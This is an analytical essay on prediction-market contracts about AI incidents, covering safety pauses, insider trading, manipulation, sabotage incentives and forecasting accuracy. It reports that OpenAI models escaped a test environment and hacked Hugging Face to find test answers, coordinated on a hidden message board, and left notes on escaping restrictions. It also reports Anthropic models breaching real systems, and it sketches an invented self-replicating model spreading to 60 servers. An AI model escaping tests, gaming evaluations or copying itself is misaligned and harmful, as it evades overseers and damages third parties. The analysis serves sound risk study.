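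In early June 2026 the price on Solflare was 13%. ClearMarket's page *Will any major AI company pause research for safety reasons before 2027?*, which collects the rules and prices of such contracts, showed 10% on June 3. Traders had exchanged about $5,000 since the contract opened, including $4 in the previous day. With so little trading, the three-point gap is meaningless, and neither price is good evidence of what informed people believed.

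On August 18 OpenAI announced that it had paused some of its training for two weeks. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* that the company's largest planned runs of reinforcement learning (training in which a model learns from rewards) were still on hold, while smaller training runs, evaluations and work on products continued. OpenAI said it paused because the break-in at Hugging Face had made better security more urgent, and because an unreleased model called Astra had reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity risk in OpenAI's safety framework. The framework committed the company to pause development at that level.

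Someone holding NO could argue that OpenAI had slowed down rather than paused. Most of its work went on, the company preferred the word "pacing", and it is odd to call a run paused when it has only been planned. OpenAI also told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". In July, after OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, mentioned a pause in an interview, Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident* had raised the possibility that the company needed to rearrange its chips anyway and presented the interruption as a safety measure.

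The terms cover "any model", so a two-week halt to some training is enough even if everything else continues, and the planned runs don't have to count. Astra's rating is a safety reason whether or not the break-in was one. The suspicion about chips is harder to dismiss, because a judge cannot see a company's motives. But under the terms, the contract resolves on what the sources document, and OpenAI's stated reason was safety. A judge following the full terms should still decide YES.

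A later pause makes the question easier to decide. *Managing frontier AI risk* (OpenAI, November 2026) reports that OpenAI paused both the training and the evaluation of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, after a research model gained limited internet access. Even someone who thought the August pause was too partial to count would find it hard to reject this one.

An event before either of them may also have qualified. At the end of July, Anthropic stopped all cybersecurity evaluations that could reach the internet while it reviewed its testing systems, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing*. Testing a model could count as "any other AI research", even though it isn't development or training in the usual sense. The contract might therefore have paid out because one company suspended a set of tests, although most buyers probably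 thought they were betting on a dramatic halt.

The table compares Kalshi's wordings with a narrower one from Metaculus, which Manifold copied for *Will OpenAI, DeepMind, or Anthropic announce a pause on large training runs*. To resolve yes, the Metaculus question required a company to announce a pause of any length, for safety reasons, on all training runs above a certain size. The Metaculus question closed at the end of 2025, so the last column shows only how its wording would have applied to the events of 2026.

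| Event in 2026 | Kalshi's full terms | Kalshi's summary | Metaculus' wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic stops some cybersecurity tests, July | Arguable | Arguable, and needs The New York Times | No |
| OpenAI stops some training, August | Yes | Yes, if The New York Times reports it | Probably, if no large runs continued |
| OpenAI stops training its most capable models, September | Yes | Yes, if The New York Times reports it | Yes |

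Searches in early December 2026 found no public record of whether or how Kalshi had settled the contract. Under the full terms, a qualifying pause makes the contract expire early, and Kalshi normally pays within a day unless it reviews the outcome. If the contract was still trading in December, Kalshi had either rejected OpenAI's pauses or not yet ruled on them.

By October, market prices implied a much higher rate of pauses. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Polymarket puts a 40% chance on Anthropic pausing AI training this month* (2026) reports that price on October 10, with 21 days of the month left. At a constant rate, that is about 8.9 pauses a year, while Kalshi's June price of 10% over 212 days implied about 0.18 a year for all four companies together. OpenAI had paused twice in between, which explains some of the change, but the two contracts may also have had different requirements.

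The 40% price does not support 24/7 Wall St.'s warning to investors that a pause of any length would hit suppliers of chips and power first. If a brief halt to one project is enough for YES, most of that 40% could come from pauses too small for those suppliers to notice. OpenAI's August pause lasted two weeks for most of the work it affected, and the resulting safeguards add about 20% to the computing needed for parts of the company's training. An investor worried about chip sales would need a contract on how much training a company stopped and for how long.

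### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI has acknowledged that its models escaped a test environment in July 2026 and broke into the model-hosting site Hugging Face. The models were taking a cybersecurity test and were apparently looking for information about the answers. OpenAI had run them without the filters that stop its public models from attempting risky hacking, because it wanted to measure their full abilities.

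A contract on how many companies OpenAI's models had hacked could reasonably resolve at one or at five, because people have described the same facts differently. Forlini writes that the models hacked Hugging Face and four other services. According to the OpenAI update that Astral Codex Ten quotes, the models compromised Hugging Face's whole platform, but only individual accounts on the other four services, using passwords or keys that were already publicly exposed. They used one account to relay traffic and another to store data, and they only read from the remaining two.

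According to Astral Codex Ten, Reuters reported that the models were loose for almost a week before anyone caught them. OpenAI staff later said at a security conference that the company's agents had been working together for months, leaving notes for one another on a message board that employees did not know about. By August 18, OpenAI had not published a full technical report, and the public did not know exactly what instructions the models had received.

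Hugging Face could not identify the attacker from its own records. It analysed the intruder's actions using GLM-5.2, the Chinese model that appears in Zhou and Freeman's experiments, but the analysis explained only some of the technical details and not who was responsible. OpenAI then discovered and disclosed that its own models had carried out the attack. If OpenAI had not checked, or had not disclosed what it found, a question on whether an AI was responsible might have resolved NO.

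Hugging Face and OpenAI also had reasons to favour particular versions of the story. Astral Codex Ten points out that Hugging Face benefits when open-weight models become more popular, and that its chief executive shared posts praising GLM-5.2 for defending the company. The attack had already succeeded by the time anyone used GLM-5.2. OpenAI's main interest was to avoid trouble. A judge can more readily accept a company's statements when they go against its own interest.

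Nobody outside OpenAI could say whether the models had also taken any of the company's weights. The Metaculus question *Will it be confirmed before 2027* is about whether somebody will confirm that the "swarm" of agents took any. In September 2026, 14 forecasters put the chance at 7%.

On the evidence available in August, a judge could not find that anybody had confirmed a theft of OpenAI's weights. The agents were at large for days, and they controlled one account for storing data and another for passing traffic out. Three people told Reuters that an agent had left notes inside OpenAI's systems on how to escape its restrictions. These facts are grounds for suspicion, but they show only that a theft might have been possible. Nobody has reported finding the weights anywhere they should not be, and the agents were after test answers, which they could get without copying themselves.

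The 7% is the chance of a confirmed theft. A forecaster who accepts that figure but thinks a theft would have only a one-in-four chance of coming to light before 2027 must put the chance of a theft, confirmed or not, at 28%.

If the question resolves NO, she still has to allow for a theft that nobody confirmed, with a probability of

0.28 × 0.75 / 0.93 = 0.23

So a NO resolution would lower her estimate only from 28% to 23%. Given her view of the evidence, a newspaper would be wrong to report the result as proof that the weights were safe.

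It is also unclear who could confirm a theft. Almost anyone would accept an admission by OpenAI. A report based on three unnamed employees might convince most readers, but a strict judge could refuse to call it confirmation if OpenAI denied it. The company that hosted the storage account might have a record of how much data the agents put there. A total of only a few megabytes would nearly rule out the theft of a large model through that account, but if the total were several hundred gigabytes, investigators would want to know what the files were.

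### What would prove replication

The following incident is invented. In May 2028 a developer tests an agent that runs on a private research model. Somebody accidentally leaves the test connected to the internet. The agent finds a cloud account with a weak password and sends the model's weights, a 200-gigabyte file, to a server there. The copy starts up and spreads. Within three weeks, before the developer notices, there are 60 complete copies on servers at 14 companies.

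People in several organisations would each hold part of the evidence.

| Evidence | Who holds it | What it could prove | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcripts of the original agent | The developer | How the weights got out, and whether a person chose the target | What the copies did later |
| Records of outgoing traffic | The developer and cloud companies | That about 200 gigabytes went to a particular server | What the data was, if the agent encrypted it |
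| Files on an infected server | The victim or its cloud company | That the weights came from the developer | Whether the model ever ran |
| Records of programs and chip use | The victim or its cloud company | That the copy was working | Where its commands came from |
| Connections between infected servers | Cloud companies and internet providers | Which server sent files to which, and when | Whether a copy or a distant agent was in charge |

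Investigators could identify an exact copy by its hash, a short code calculated from a file. Two files with the same hash are almost certainly identical. But if the agent compresses the weights, the hash changes completely, even though the model still works. Investigators would then have to compare the weights in the two files, which would require the developer's original if the model is private. If the model is open-weight, anybody with an infected disk could make the comparison.

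The hardest thing to prove would be that a copy had made another copy. In Anthropic's test with simulated devices, GLM-5.2 stayed on one server and directed every installation. An outbreak run in the same way could leave identical files on 60 servers even though no copy had made another. To rule that out, investigators would need to show that the commands that infected a new server came from a model running on the previous one. The previous server's saved transcripts would be the best evidence. If the copy had deleted them, investigators could check whether that server was in contact with any other infected machine when it sent the commands. They could also run a recovered copy on an isolated network, but this would prove only that the copy could replicate.

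Whether anyone can prove a chain also depends on how many victims cooperate. Suppose there is a 40% chance that any one server's logs have survived and that its owner will share them. The model question requires a copy that made a working copy, which then made another, so investigators need logs from three servers in a row. The chance of getting all three for a particular chain is 0.4³, or 6.4%. If the 60 servers formed 20 separate chains of three, the chance of proving at least one would be

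1 − (1 − 0.064)^20 = 73%

The real figure would probably be lower, because victims often have the same reasons for refusing, and one lawyer's advice could keep a dozen companies quiet. But the estimate still suggests that a large outbreak would be much easier to prove than a small one, even if most victims said nothing. An outbreak of 50 servers at ten companies might meet a contract's rules and still be too small to prove.

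Many victims would not know they had anything to report. Anthropic searched more than 141,000 test runs after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, and Axios reports that it found three organisations whose systems its models had entered, the first of them in April. It reached two of them, and neither had noticed the intrusion. In one incident, a model uploaded malicious software to a public code library. The software stayed there for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems, including one belonging to a security company. Without Anthropic's search, these incidents might never have become public.

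OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed what they found, which is evidence that a developer would not always hide an incident. However, outsiders know only about the incidents that companies chose to disclose. Anthropic did not name the three organisations, so an independent investigator could not easily ask them for their logs. The developer in the invented case could face lawsuits, regulators and anxious customers. It could also have a good reason to withhold the most useful evidence, because a full account of how the model spread would help others repeat it.

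A victim that found a copy might keep quiet to avoid revealing its weak security. It could also wipe the infected server to get back to work, which would destroy the files and logs that investigators needed. Hugging Face spoke openly about its break-in, but a hospital or a bank would have less to gain from publicity.

If police suspected that someone had released the model on purpose, they might hold back the logs to avoid warning the suspect or weakening a prosecution, and a trial could come years after a contract's deadline. They would have less reason for secrecy if the release was an accident, as it is here, but they might not investigate an accident at all. A contract writer who wants police findings to count has to allow for findings that arrive after the deadline.

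Suppose that in August 2028 the developer admits in a short statement that its model copied itself to 60 servers, but releases no logs. A contract with sources like those in Kalshi's full terms could pay YES at once, because the developer's own announcement would count. If only The New York Times counted, traders would have to wait for an article. The statement would not be enough for the model question, which requires a technical report from people who examined the infected machines or their logs.

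Five of the 14 companies then let a security firm examine one server each. The firm finds a complete, working copy on all five. Using this evidence and records from the cloud companies, it estimates that the total of 60 is about right. But all five copies came straight from the first server, and the other nine companies refuse to take part. The arbiter cannot tell whether any copy made another and therefore resolves the model question at 50%. If a sixth company had shared logs of a copy that came from another copy and then made one of its own, every YES contract would have paid $1 instead of 50 cents.

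## Insiders, manipulation and the incentive to cause the event

If a research model escaped and spread to other companies' servers, employees of the developer and of the affected companies could know weeks before the public did, and could buy YES in the meantime. People without inside information could also try to profit, by pushing up the price to start a rumour or by releasing a worm themselves.

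### Betting on inside knowledge

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a US non-profit, was collecting signatures for a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. On May 20, ten days before the center published it, a Manifold user who knew about the statement opened a market on whether a well-known statement on AI risk would appear by the end of the month. Traders without inside knowledge quickly bet the price down from 50% to 10%. One trader who worked on AI was already buying YES, in bets worth about $3 each. On May 23 another user saw the text, the signatories and the release date and told two others, and all three bet heavily on YES.

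The Center was still gathering signatures and preparing for the press, and an early leak could have spoiled the launch, so it asked the market's creator to delete the market. He sold his shares and asked Manifold to remove the market, but Manifold had no policy of deleting markets to protect secrets. He then hid some comments and changed his username, which made other traders more curious.

A few insiders agreed not to buy above 55% so they could keep buying cheaply without attracting attention. Some also filled the comments with jokes, and other users began to think the buying was a prank. One of Manifold's best forecasters was 95% sure that somebody had inside information, but he thought the release might slip to June or July, so he bet against May and lost money. On the morning of May 30 the price was still 59%. Katja Grace, an AI researcher who had signed the statement, waited until it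 was public and then bought YES up to 92%. The Center announced the statement on Twitter 24 minutes after her first bet.

Inside knowledge made this price more accurate, since 59% was much closer to the truth than 10%. But insiders earn more if the price stays wrong while they buy, so they have a reason to hide what they know.

People also appear to have bet real money using AI companies' secrets. OpenAI fired an employee for using confidential information on prediction markets such as Polymarket, according to a WIRED report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading*. OpenAI told WIRED that its ban on staff using such information for personal gain covers prediction markets. It did not name the employee or describe the trades.

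The data firm Unusual Whales flagged 77 positions in 60 wallets as possible insider bets on OpenAI. Some were on the release dates of GPT-5 and the video model Sora, according to Gizmodo. Particle.news' *OpenAI Fires Employee Over Use of Confidential Data on Prediction Markets* adds that 13 new wallets staked $309,486 before OpenAI launched its web browser. None of this proves insider trading, because anyone who searches thousands of bets for well-timed ones will also find some lucky guesses.

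### Whether to allow it

The argument for allowing insider trading is that a prediction market exists to collect information, and insiders have the best information. It is most persuasive when a company is hiding something. Suppose a developer finds that its model has spread to strangers' servers, and its managers decide to keep quiet. If several employees bought YES and the price rose from 5% to 60%, journalists and server owners would have a reason to investigate, but they could not learn from the price which servers to check. An employee would do more good by telling a regulator or a reporter what had happened.

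A bet can also give an insider a reason to keep an incident secret. An employee who holds NO and helps decide when the company reports an outbreak could win by delaying the report until after the contract's deadline for evidence.

The first argument against insider trading is that it is unfair to the people who lose to insiders. Their losses also widen the gap between the prices at which others can buy and sell. Imagine 1,000 different $1 contracts, each with a 10% chance of paying out, and one trader for each. Suppose 200 of the traders are insiders who know the outcome, and the other 800 buy or sell at random. There will be 420 buyers, 60 of whom will win, so somebody who sells to all of them must charge about 14 cents a contract to break even. There will be 580 sellers, and only 40 of their contracts will pay out, so somebody who buys from all of them can pay only about 7 cents. Without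 insiders, both prices could be 10 cents. Ordinary traders pay for that gap, and some of them will stop trading.

Insiders' bets can also reveal secrets. The Anti-Corruption Data Collective's *Classifying Insider Trading Risk* (2026) examined 78,496 long-shot bets on Polymarket and identified 152 suspicious wallets in markets on military action. It warns that if speculators can spot insiders' bets and act on them in real time, so can armies and intelligence agencies. A criminal running an AI worm could watch a replication market in the same way. If the price jumped, he might guess that investigators had found the worm and delete its logs before they could copy them.

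For AI incidents, the case against insider trading seems stronger. Insiders have other ways to raise the alarm, and their trading could drive away the few outside traders that thin markets depend on.

### What happened to insiders in 2026

In February 2026 the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) warned that its rules against fraud apply to event contracts, including when someone trades on confidential information in breach of a duty of trust. The *2026 Mid-Year Prediction Market Report* (2026), by the law firm K&L Gates, describes the cases that followed. In April federal prosecutors charged Gannon Ken Van Dyke, a US Army master sergeant, with betting on the secret operation that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. They allege that he staked about $34,000 on Polymarket and made about $410,000.

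In May prosecutors charged Michele Spagnuolo, a Google security engineer, with using the company's unpublished search rankings to make about $1.2 million on Polymarket. Fortune (2026) quotes Jay Clayton, the US Attorney in the case, as saying that corporate insiders "cannot use confidential business information to turn a profit in our markets". Prosecutors also allege that Van Dyke used software to disguise his location and reach Polymarket's offshore exchange, so trading outside the exchanges that the CFTC oversees does not guarantee that an insider will avoid prosecution.

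In both cases prosecutors relied on a duty to keep the information secret. An OpenAI engineer who bet on an unannounced release would probably be breaking such a duty, as would a security contractor who bet on a break-in at a client. Someone who found a worm on her own server might have no such duty, and could perhaps bet on it legally. US government employees are also banned from trading on non-public information from their work, and this ban would cover officials who test AI models.

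The authorities will soon have more information about who is trading. *CFTC Finalises Event Contract Data Reporting Rule* (Tupikova, 2026) reports that exchanges will have to collect data on traders' identities from January 29, 2027. Polymarket has hired a former FBI official to look for insiders. At least two of its investigations have gone to the CFTC, according to NPR's *Polymarket has investigated 'dozens' of election-related cases* (2026).

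### Buying a headline

Some people trade to change what others believe. K&L Gates says researchers have warned that political groups, governments and large traders could use prediction markets this way. The cost depends on how much other traders will bet against them.

Suppose the true chance of replication in the wild is p, and a manipulator wants to hold the price at a higher level, m. Other traders have S dollars to spend on NO, which costs 1 − m, so they can buy S/(1 − m) contracts. To stop the price from falling, the manipulator must buy the same number of YES contracts. Each costs him m and is worth p on average, so he expects to lose

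S × (m − p) / (1 − m)

Someone who wants to hide a real danger has to do the reverse and buy NO to keep the price below the true chance. The table compares the two strategies when other traders have $10,000 to bet against the manipulator.

| Aim | True chance | Price he wants | Contracts he must buy | Money he ties up | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False alarm | 5% | 30% | 14,286 YES | $4,286 | $3,571 |
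| False calm | 30% | 5% | 200,000 NO | $190,000 | $50,000 |

Creating a false alarm is 14 times cheaper than creating false reassurance. At 5 cents a contract, $10,000 buys 200,000 YES contracts, and anyone who wants to hold the price down has to take the other side of every one. So, as far as deliberate manipulation is concerned, an unexpectedly high price on a thinly traded incident market is weaker evidence than an unexpectedly low one.

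Inflating the price modestly could cost a manipulator even less. On a three-year contract that pays no interest, traders who put the chance at 2% would not bet against a price of 12 cents, because doing so would lock up their money. The manipulator might therefore only have to buy the contracts already on offer below 12 cents, and the price could then stay there for months.

Even a small effect on share prices could repay the cost. An investor who has bet $10 million against a chip company would recover $3,571 if its shares fell by about 0.036%. A security firm might gain more than that from one new customer who read that an AI outbreak had a 30% chance. Journalists do report such prices. 24/7 Wall St., for example, cited a 40% chance of a pause at Anthropic to warn investors about chip suppliers.

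One reason to tolerate this kind of manipulation is that the manipulator's losses go to the traders who correct the price. At a price of 30%, a NO share costs 70 cents. If the true chance is 5%, the share is worth 95 cents on average, so the expected return is 36%. That should attract traders who would otherwise have ignored the question, and as they arrive, the manipulator has to spend more to hold the price.

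But those traders cannot be sure that the buyer is a manipulator. He might be an insider who knows that an outbreak has begun. A trader who would otherwise put the chance at 5% should not bet against him if she thinks there is more than a 26% chance that he knows, because YES would then be worth more than 30 cents to her. Traders on the 2023 statement similarly had to decide whether the buyers were informed or joking. Effective rules against insider trading would therefore also make manipulation easier to correct.

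A journalist can reduce the risk of being misled by using the average price over a week and reporting how much money it would take to move the price. A price that someone could halve with $500 is probably too easy to manipulate to put in a headline.

### Causing the event

A trader who has bet that a model will self-replicate could release a worm to win the bet. People have long had similar fears about "assassination markets", where someone could bet on a person's death and then kill them. White's *Trump Jr.-advised prediction markets invite bets on president’s demise* describes how Kalshi and Polymarket opened markets on whether Donald Trump would leave office by the end of the year, while rumours of his death were spreading. The markets soon attracted a combined $1.5 million in bets.

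How much a saboteur could win depends partly on how large a position the exchange allows. Kalshi's contract on an AI safety pause sets a "position accountability level" of $25,000 for each trader. When a trader reaches such a level, the exchange can ask him to explain his position and stop adding to it, so the level is less strict than a fixed cap. It is unclear from the terms whether the $25,000 refers to what the trader pays or what he could collect.

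Suppose Kalshi listed a replication contract at 5 cents with the same $25,000 level. If that figure refers to the payout, a saboteur could buy 25,000 contracts for $1,250 and make a profit of $23,750. If it refers to what he pays, he could buy 500,000 contracts and make $475,000. But other traders would have to put up that $475,000 by buying NO, and only about $5,000 had traded on the pause contract from its opening to early June 2026. In a market that small, he would probably win a few thousand dollars at most.

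A bettor able to cause the outbreak could make more from ordinary crime. A worm that took over 50 servers with suitable chips would give him computing power worth $1,200 to $2,400 a day at normal rental prices, or at least $25,000 over three weeks. A single $100,000 ransom would earn him four times as much as the smaller bet. To win a bet, he would also need investigators to find the worm, trace how it spread and publish their results before the deadline, whereas a thief benefits if nobody notices it. The police could then find his name among those who had bet on the outbreak.

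This is a good reply to the fear of sabotage while markets are small, but not at larger volumes. Suppose a replication contract became popular and a saboteur could buy two million contracts at an average of 10 cents, for a stake of $200,000. If his worm had a 30% chance of meeting the rules and being proved in time, his expected profit would be $400,000. With 25,000 contracts at 5 cents, the same chance would give him an expected profit of only $6,250. Van Dyke allegedly made about $410,000 on subjects as narrow as US forces in Venezuela, which shows that one person can find enough people to bet against once a question draws public interest.

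A criminal could bet in addition to stealing or demanding ransoms, so the harm from a contract depends on how often the extra money would change his mind. Even a small effect would matter. If a contract raised the chance of a worm that does $200 million of damage by a tenth of a percentage point, the expected harm would be $200,000, which is more than most thinly traded prices are worth to the public.

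A sponsor can limit how much a saboteur can win from her. If she uses Hanson's automated market maker with the liquidity parameter b set to 8,500 and opens the market at 5%, she can lose at most about $25,500. That is also the most a saboteur can win if no one else trades, but if others do, he can win their money too.

Careless wording makes a YES cheaper to cause. If a real-money contract used the AI Warning Signs rules, which may count copies on rented machines, a trader could rent 50 machines from two companies for perhaps $2,400, run a worm on them and collect $25,000 without harming anybody. The model question prevents this by requiring the worm to spread to machines whose users haven't agreed to it, but a trader who still wanted to cause a YES would then have to attack real victims.

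A trader may also be able to tamper with the measurement instead of causing the event. K&L Gates cites a Wall Street Journal report on whether someone tampered with a temperature reading to win a bet on Polymarket. In a replication market, a trader could plant copies of the model and false logs on servers he expected investigators to examine.

### The flight-cancellation contracts

In July 2026 Kalshi planned to let users bet on how many flights an airport would cancel. *Kalshi hits pause on flight cancellation contracts* (Roberts, 2026) reports that critics imagined airport workers colluding to cancel flights, or criminals phoning in false threats. FlightAware, a flight-tracking service, also objected to Kalshi's use of its data. Kalshi dropped the plan, at least for now, a day after it was due to start.

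The contract had some protection against manipulation. It covered cancellations across a whole airport, which are harder to cause than the cancellation of one flight, and its rules banned security staff and airport and union officials from betting. Hoax threats against airports also carry heavy criminal penalties. Kalshi's spokesperson argued that conference organisers and other businesses could use the contracts to insure themselves against disruption.

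It is hard to tell how much the fear of sabotage mattered, because Kalshi faced the data dispute at the same time. But a replication contract would probably be harder to defend. An exchange can identify the people who run an airport and ban them from trading, but anyone who can download an open-weight model might be able to release a worm. Cloud companies and insurers could use the contract to offset losses, as conference organisers could with a flight contract, but a few thousand dollars of trading would not cover much damage.

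### Contracts on crime and harm under US law

US law lets the CFTC prohibit an event contract that involves terrorism, assassination, war, gaming or any unlawful activity if the agency finds the contract contrary to the public interest. On December 4, 2026, it approved a rule on how it will use this power (Newsroom America, *CFTC Approves Final Rule on Event Contracts Involving Enumerated Activities*, 2026). According to Gayed (*The CFTC Just Wrote the Prediction-Market Rulebook*, 2026), a contract "involves" one of these activities only if something that happens within the activity determines who gets paid, and even then the ban is not automatic. The rule takes effect 60 days after official publication.

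In its June proposal for the rule, the CFTC (2026) said that a contract on whether somebody will commit a murder involves unlawful activity. It said that a contract on whether a court will convict a fraudster does not, because the bet settles on the court's decision, which is lawful. Its example of a contract involving terrorism was one on a politically motivated cyberattack that shuts down New York's electricity transmission for more than a day.

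Breaking into other people's computers is a crime, so a contract that paid only when a criminal released a worm would clearly fall within the rule. A contract on the first self-replicating model is a less clear case, because it would also pay if a model escaped by accident. The proposal would treat a broadly worded contract as involving terrorism, war or assassination if any of them could lead to a payout, unless its terms excluded that. A political group could release a worm to intimidate a government, so an exchange might have to exclude such worms. The arbiter would then have to decide why someone had released a worm, and the motive might never become known.

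An exchange might not be able to avoid the problem by making the contract depend on an official report, the way the fraud example depends on a court's decision. In the New York example, payment depends on a federal agency attributing the attack to a political or state-sponsored group, but the CFTC still classed the contract as terrorism.

The agency would then have to weigh the public interest. According to K&L Gates, the proposal's factors in a contract's favour include useful economic information and hedging, and those against it include manipulation and leaks of confidential information. A replication contract could provide useful information but would be exposed to both risks. The law firm adds that, under the proposal, contracts on terrorism would very likely be contrary to the public interest.

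Traders might be able to buy such a contract before the CFTC decided on it. Exchanges can certify that a new contract follows the rules and list it without prior review, according to the Congressional Research Service's *CFTC Issues Proposed Rule Regarding Prediction Markets*. Under the June proposal, the CFTC would have ten days after listing to open a review, which could last 90 days. It could ask the exchange to suspend trading during the review, but the exchange could refuse.

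A trader who caused the event by releasing a worm would risk manipulation charges as well as prosecution for the attack itself. In July 2026 the CFTC settled a case against the former congressman George Santos, whom it accused of manipulating a contract on an event he controlled.

### Making sabotage unprofitable

The simplest safeguard is a limit on how much each person can win. The CFTC's staff limited individual stakes when they allowed two small research markets, PredictIt and the Iowa Electronic Markets, to operate. But a saboteur could bet through friends or, on an exchange that does not check identities, open several accounts. Limits also reduce the incentive to research the question, which is already weak in markets with little trading.

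Trading bans work better when the exchange can identify the people who control the outcome. Kalshi forbids users to trade on anything they can influence directly or indirectly. It fined a candidate for governor of California $2,246 and suspended him for five years for betting on his own candidacy. A contract on an AI release could borrow from rules that the CFTC approved in 2010 for bets on cinema ticket sales. Under those rules, employees who compiled the sales figures could not trade, and film studios that traded had to keep confidential information away from their traders. Holders of large positions who controlled a film's release date had to tell the exchange about their decisions. For a contract on self-replication, a ban should cover the staff of AI developers, cloud companies, security firms and the arbiter. It would deter leaks and false evidence, but it could not be enforced against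 a criminal the exchange cannot identify.

An exchange can also write a clause that removes the profit from deliberately causing the event. Under Kalshi's contract on Trump leaving office, his death would not count as YES, and traders would instead receive the last traded price. With a worm, early reports of the outbreak could raise that price before trading ended. A saboteur who bought at 5 cents and was paid 60 would still make 55 cents a contract. Using the price from before the release would remove his profit, but it would also remove honest traders' profits, and investigators might never establish the release date.

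Canceling only the contracts of the saboteur and anyone who helped him would be fairer. The exchange would have to identify them first, so it could hold large winnings for several months while investigators looked for the source. A saboteur who expected to remain anonymous might still take the risk.

Play money removes most of the motive to cause the event, since a criminal has little reason to attack strangers' computers for mana. It does much less to prevent leaks and manipulation. The insiders who bet on the 2023 statement hid their intentions and coordinated their buying for mana. One trader questioned an insider privately, then bet more than 150,000 mana (about $1,500 at the time) on YES.

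## How well such markets have predicted

A market's price can be wrong even without manipulation. Forecasters have mostly underestimated how fast AI's abilities would grow, though most of the evidence comes from surveys rather than markets. Few questions on AI incidents have closed, so it is too early to tell whether their prices tend to be too high or too low.

### Scoring a forecast

The Brier score measures how far a forecast was from what happened. It counts YES as 1 and NO as 0, and squares the difference between that number and the probability. Suppose a forecaster gives an 80% chance that a company will release a model by June and a 30% chance that it will pause its training. The company releases the model and doesn't pause. Her scores are

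(0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 and (0.3 − 0)² = 0.09

which average 0.065. Lower is better. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who says 50% every time scores 0.25.

A forecaster is well calibrated if events happen about as often as her probabilities imply, so that those she calls 30% likely happen about 30% of the time. Calibration alone does not make forecasts useful. If three questions in ten resolve YES, someone who answers 30% to every question is perfectly calibrated, but she cannot tell the likely events from the unlikely ones. Her average Brier score would be 0.21.

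A few outcomes are weak evidence of whether a probability was right. Suppose events of some kind happen 70% of the time, and one forecaster always says 70% while another always says 60%. Their average Brier scores, where lower is better, are 0.21 and 0.22. Over ten questions, the worse forecaster gets the better score if six or fewer events happen, which has a 35% chance. After 100 questions, the worse forecaster still has about a 12% chance of being ahead. That chance falls to 5% after roughly 230 questions.

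Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, also argue that forecasting needs far more test questions than tasks with a definite right answer do. In a summer 2026 contest, for example, ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI forecasting programs by an average of 0.26 points a question, according to Wilson (2026) in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*. If the two sides were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 94% of the time.

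These calculations assume that the questions are independent, which AI questions often aren't. If models improve faster than expected, they will probably beat the forecasts for coding, mathematics and hacking all at once. If the errors on any two questions have a correlation of ρ, then n questions provide as much information as

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.2, 20 questions are worth about four, and even a thousand would be worth less than five.

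### Surveys about AI's abilities

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts with what had happened by October 2026. The general public and superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting world events, underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts did better but also underestimated it. Only AI company leaders were mostly too optimistic, and only slightly.

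Todd also scored the forecasts he made as a member of a panel run by the Forecasting Research Institute. In his two clear misses, he expected much slower progress than occurred. In April and May 2026, the panel also forecast how long a software task AI would be able to complete 80% of the time by the end of the year, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. The best model at the time could complete tasks of 1.5 hours. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives median forecasts of 3.4 hours for experts and 3.5 hours for superforecasters. Before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos, which was already close to both year-end forecasts.

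Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* scores a different group, which did better. AI Digest recruited these 421 people for a survey, mainly through its newsletter and social media. Most had worked or studied in AI, and half expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030. The table shows their median forecasts alongside some of those that Todd scored.

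| Forecast | Source | Predicted | Result | Direction of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics), end of 2025 | Epoch AI | 40% | 40.7% | About right |
| RE-Bench (AI research tasks), end of 2025 | Epoch AI | 1.1 | 1.13 | About right |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software), end of 2025 | Epoch AI | 88% | 80.9% | Too high |
| OSWorld (using a computer), end of 2025 | Epoch AI | 60% | 72.6% | Too low |
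| Cybench (hacking), end of 2025 | Epoch AI | 62% | 82% | Too low |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, end of 2025 | Epoch AI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | Too low |
| Americans who name technology as the country's top problem, end of 2025 | Epoch AI | 2% | 0.6% | Too high |
| FrontierMath, end of 2026 | Todd, his own forecast | 32% | 94% by September | Too low |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (programming), end of 2026 | Todd, his own forecast | 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 | Too low |
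| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | Todd, on superforecasters | $90 billion | $100 billion by July | Too low |

On FrontierMath, AI Digest's respondents were almost exactly right about the end of 2025. Todd gave a lower figure for a date a year later, even though he made his forecast in August 2025, months after most of them, and was more bullish than most of his panel. So the choice of forecasters can matter more than how recent their information is. AI Digest's respondents who expected human-level AI by 2030 predicted the benchmarks no more accurately than those who expected it later, so a belief in rapid progress doesn't explain the group's accuracy.

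Epoch AI's data also allow a rough test of calibration, because some respondents gave a range that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the result. On the five benchmarks, an average of 81% of those ranges contained the result, from 70% for Cybench to 87% for SWE-bench Verified. On revenue, only 58% did, so those ranges were too narrow. The benchmark average is encouraging but rests on only five results, because everyone forecast the same numbers.

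In an earlier tournament, in 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute collected forecasts from 169 experts and superforecasters on 172 questions, 38 of which have resolved. This tournament is less open to the suspicion that somebody chose the questions after seeing the answers. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities the forecasters had assigned to what AI achieved.

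| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a mathematics benchmark | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the mathematical olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
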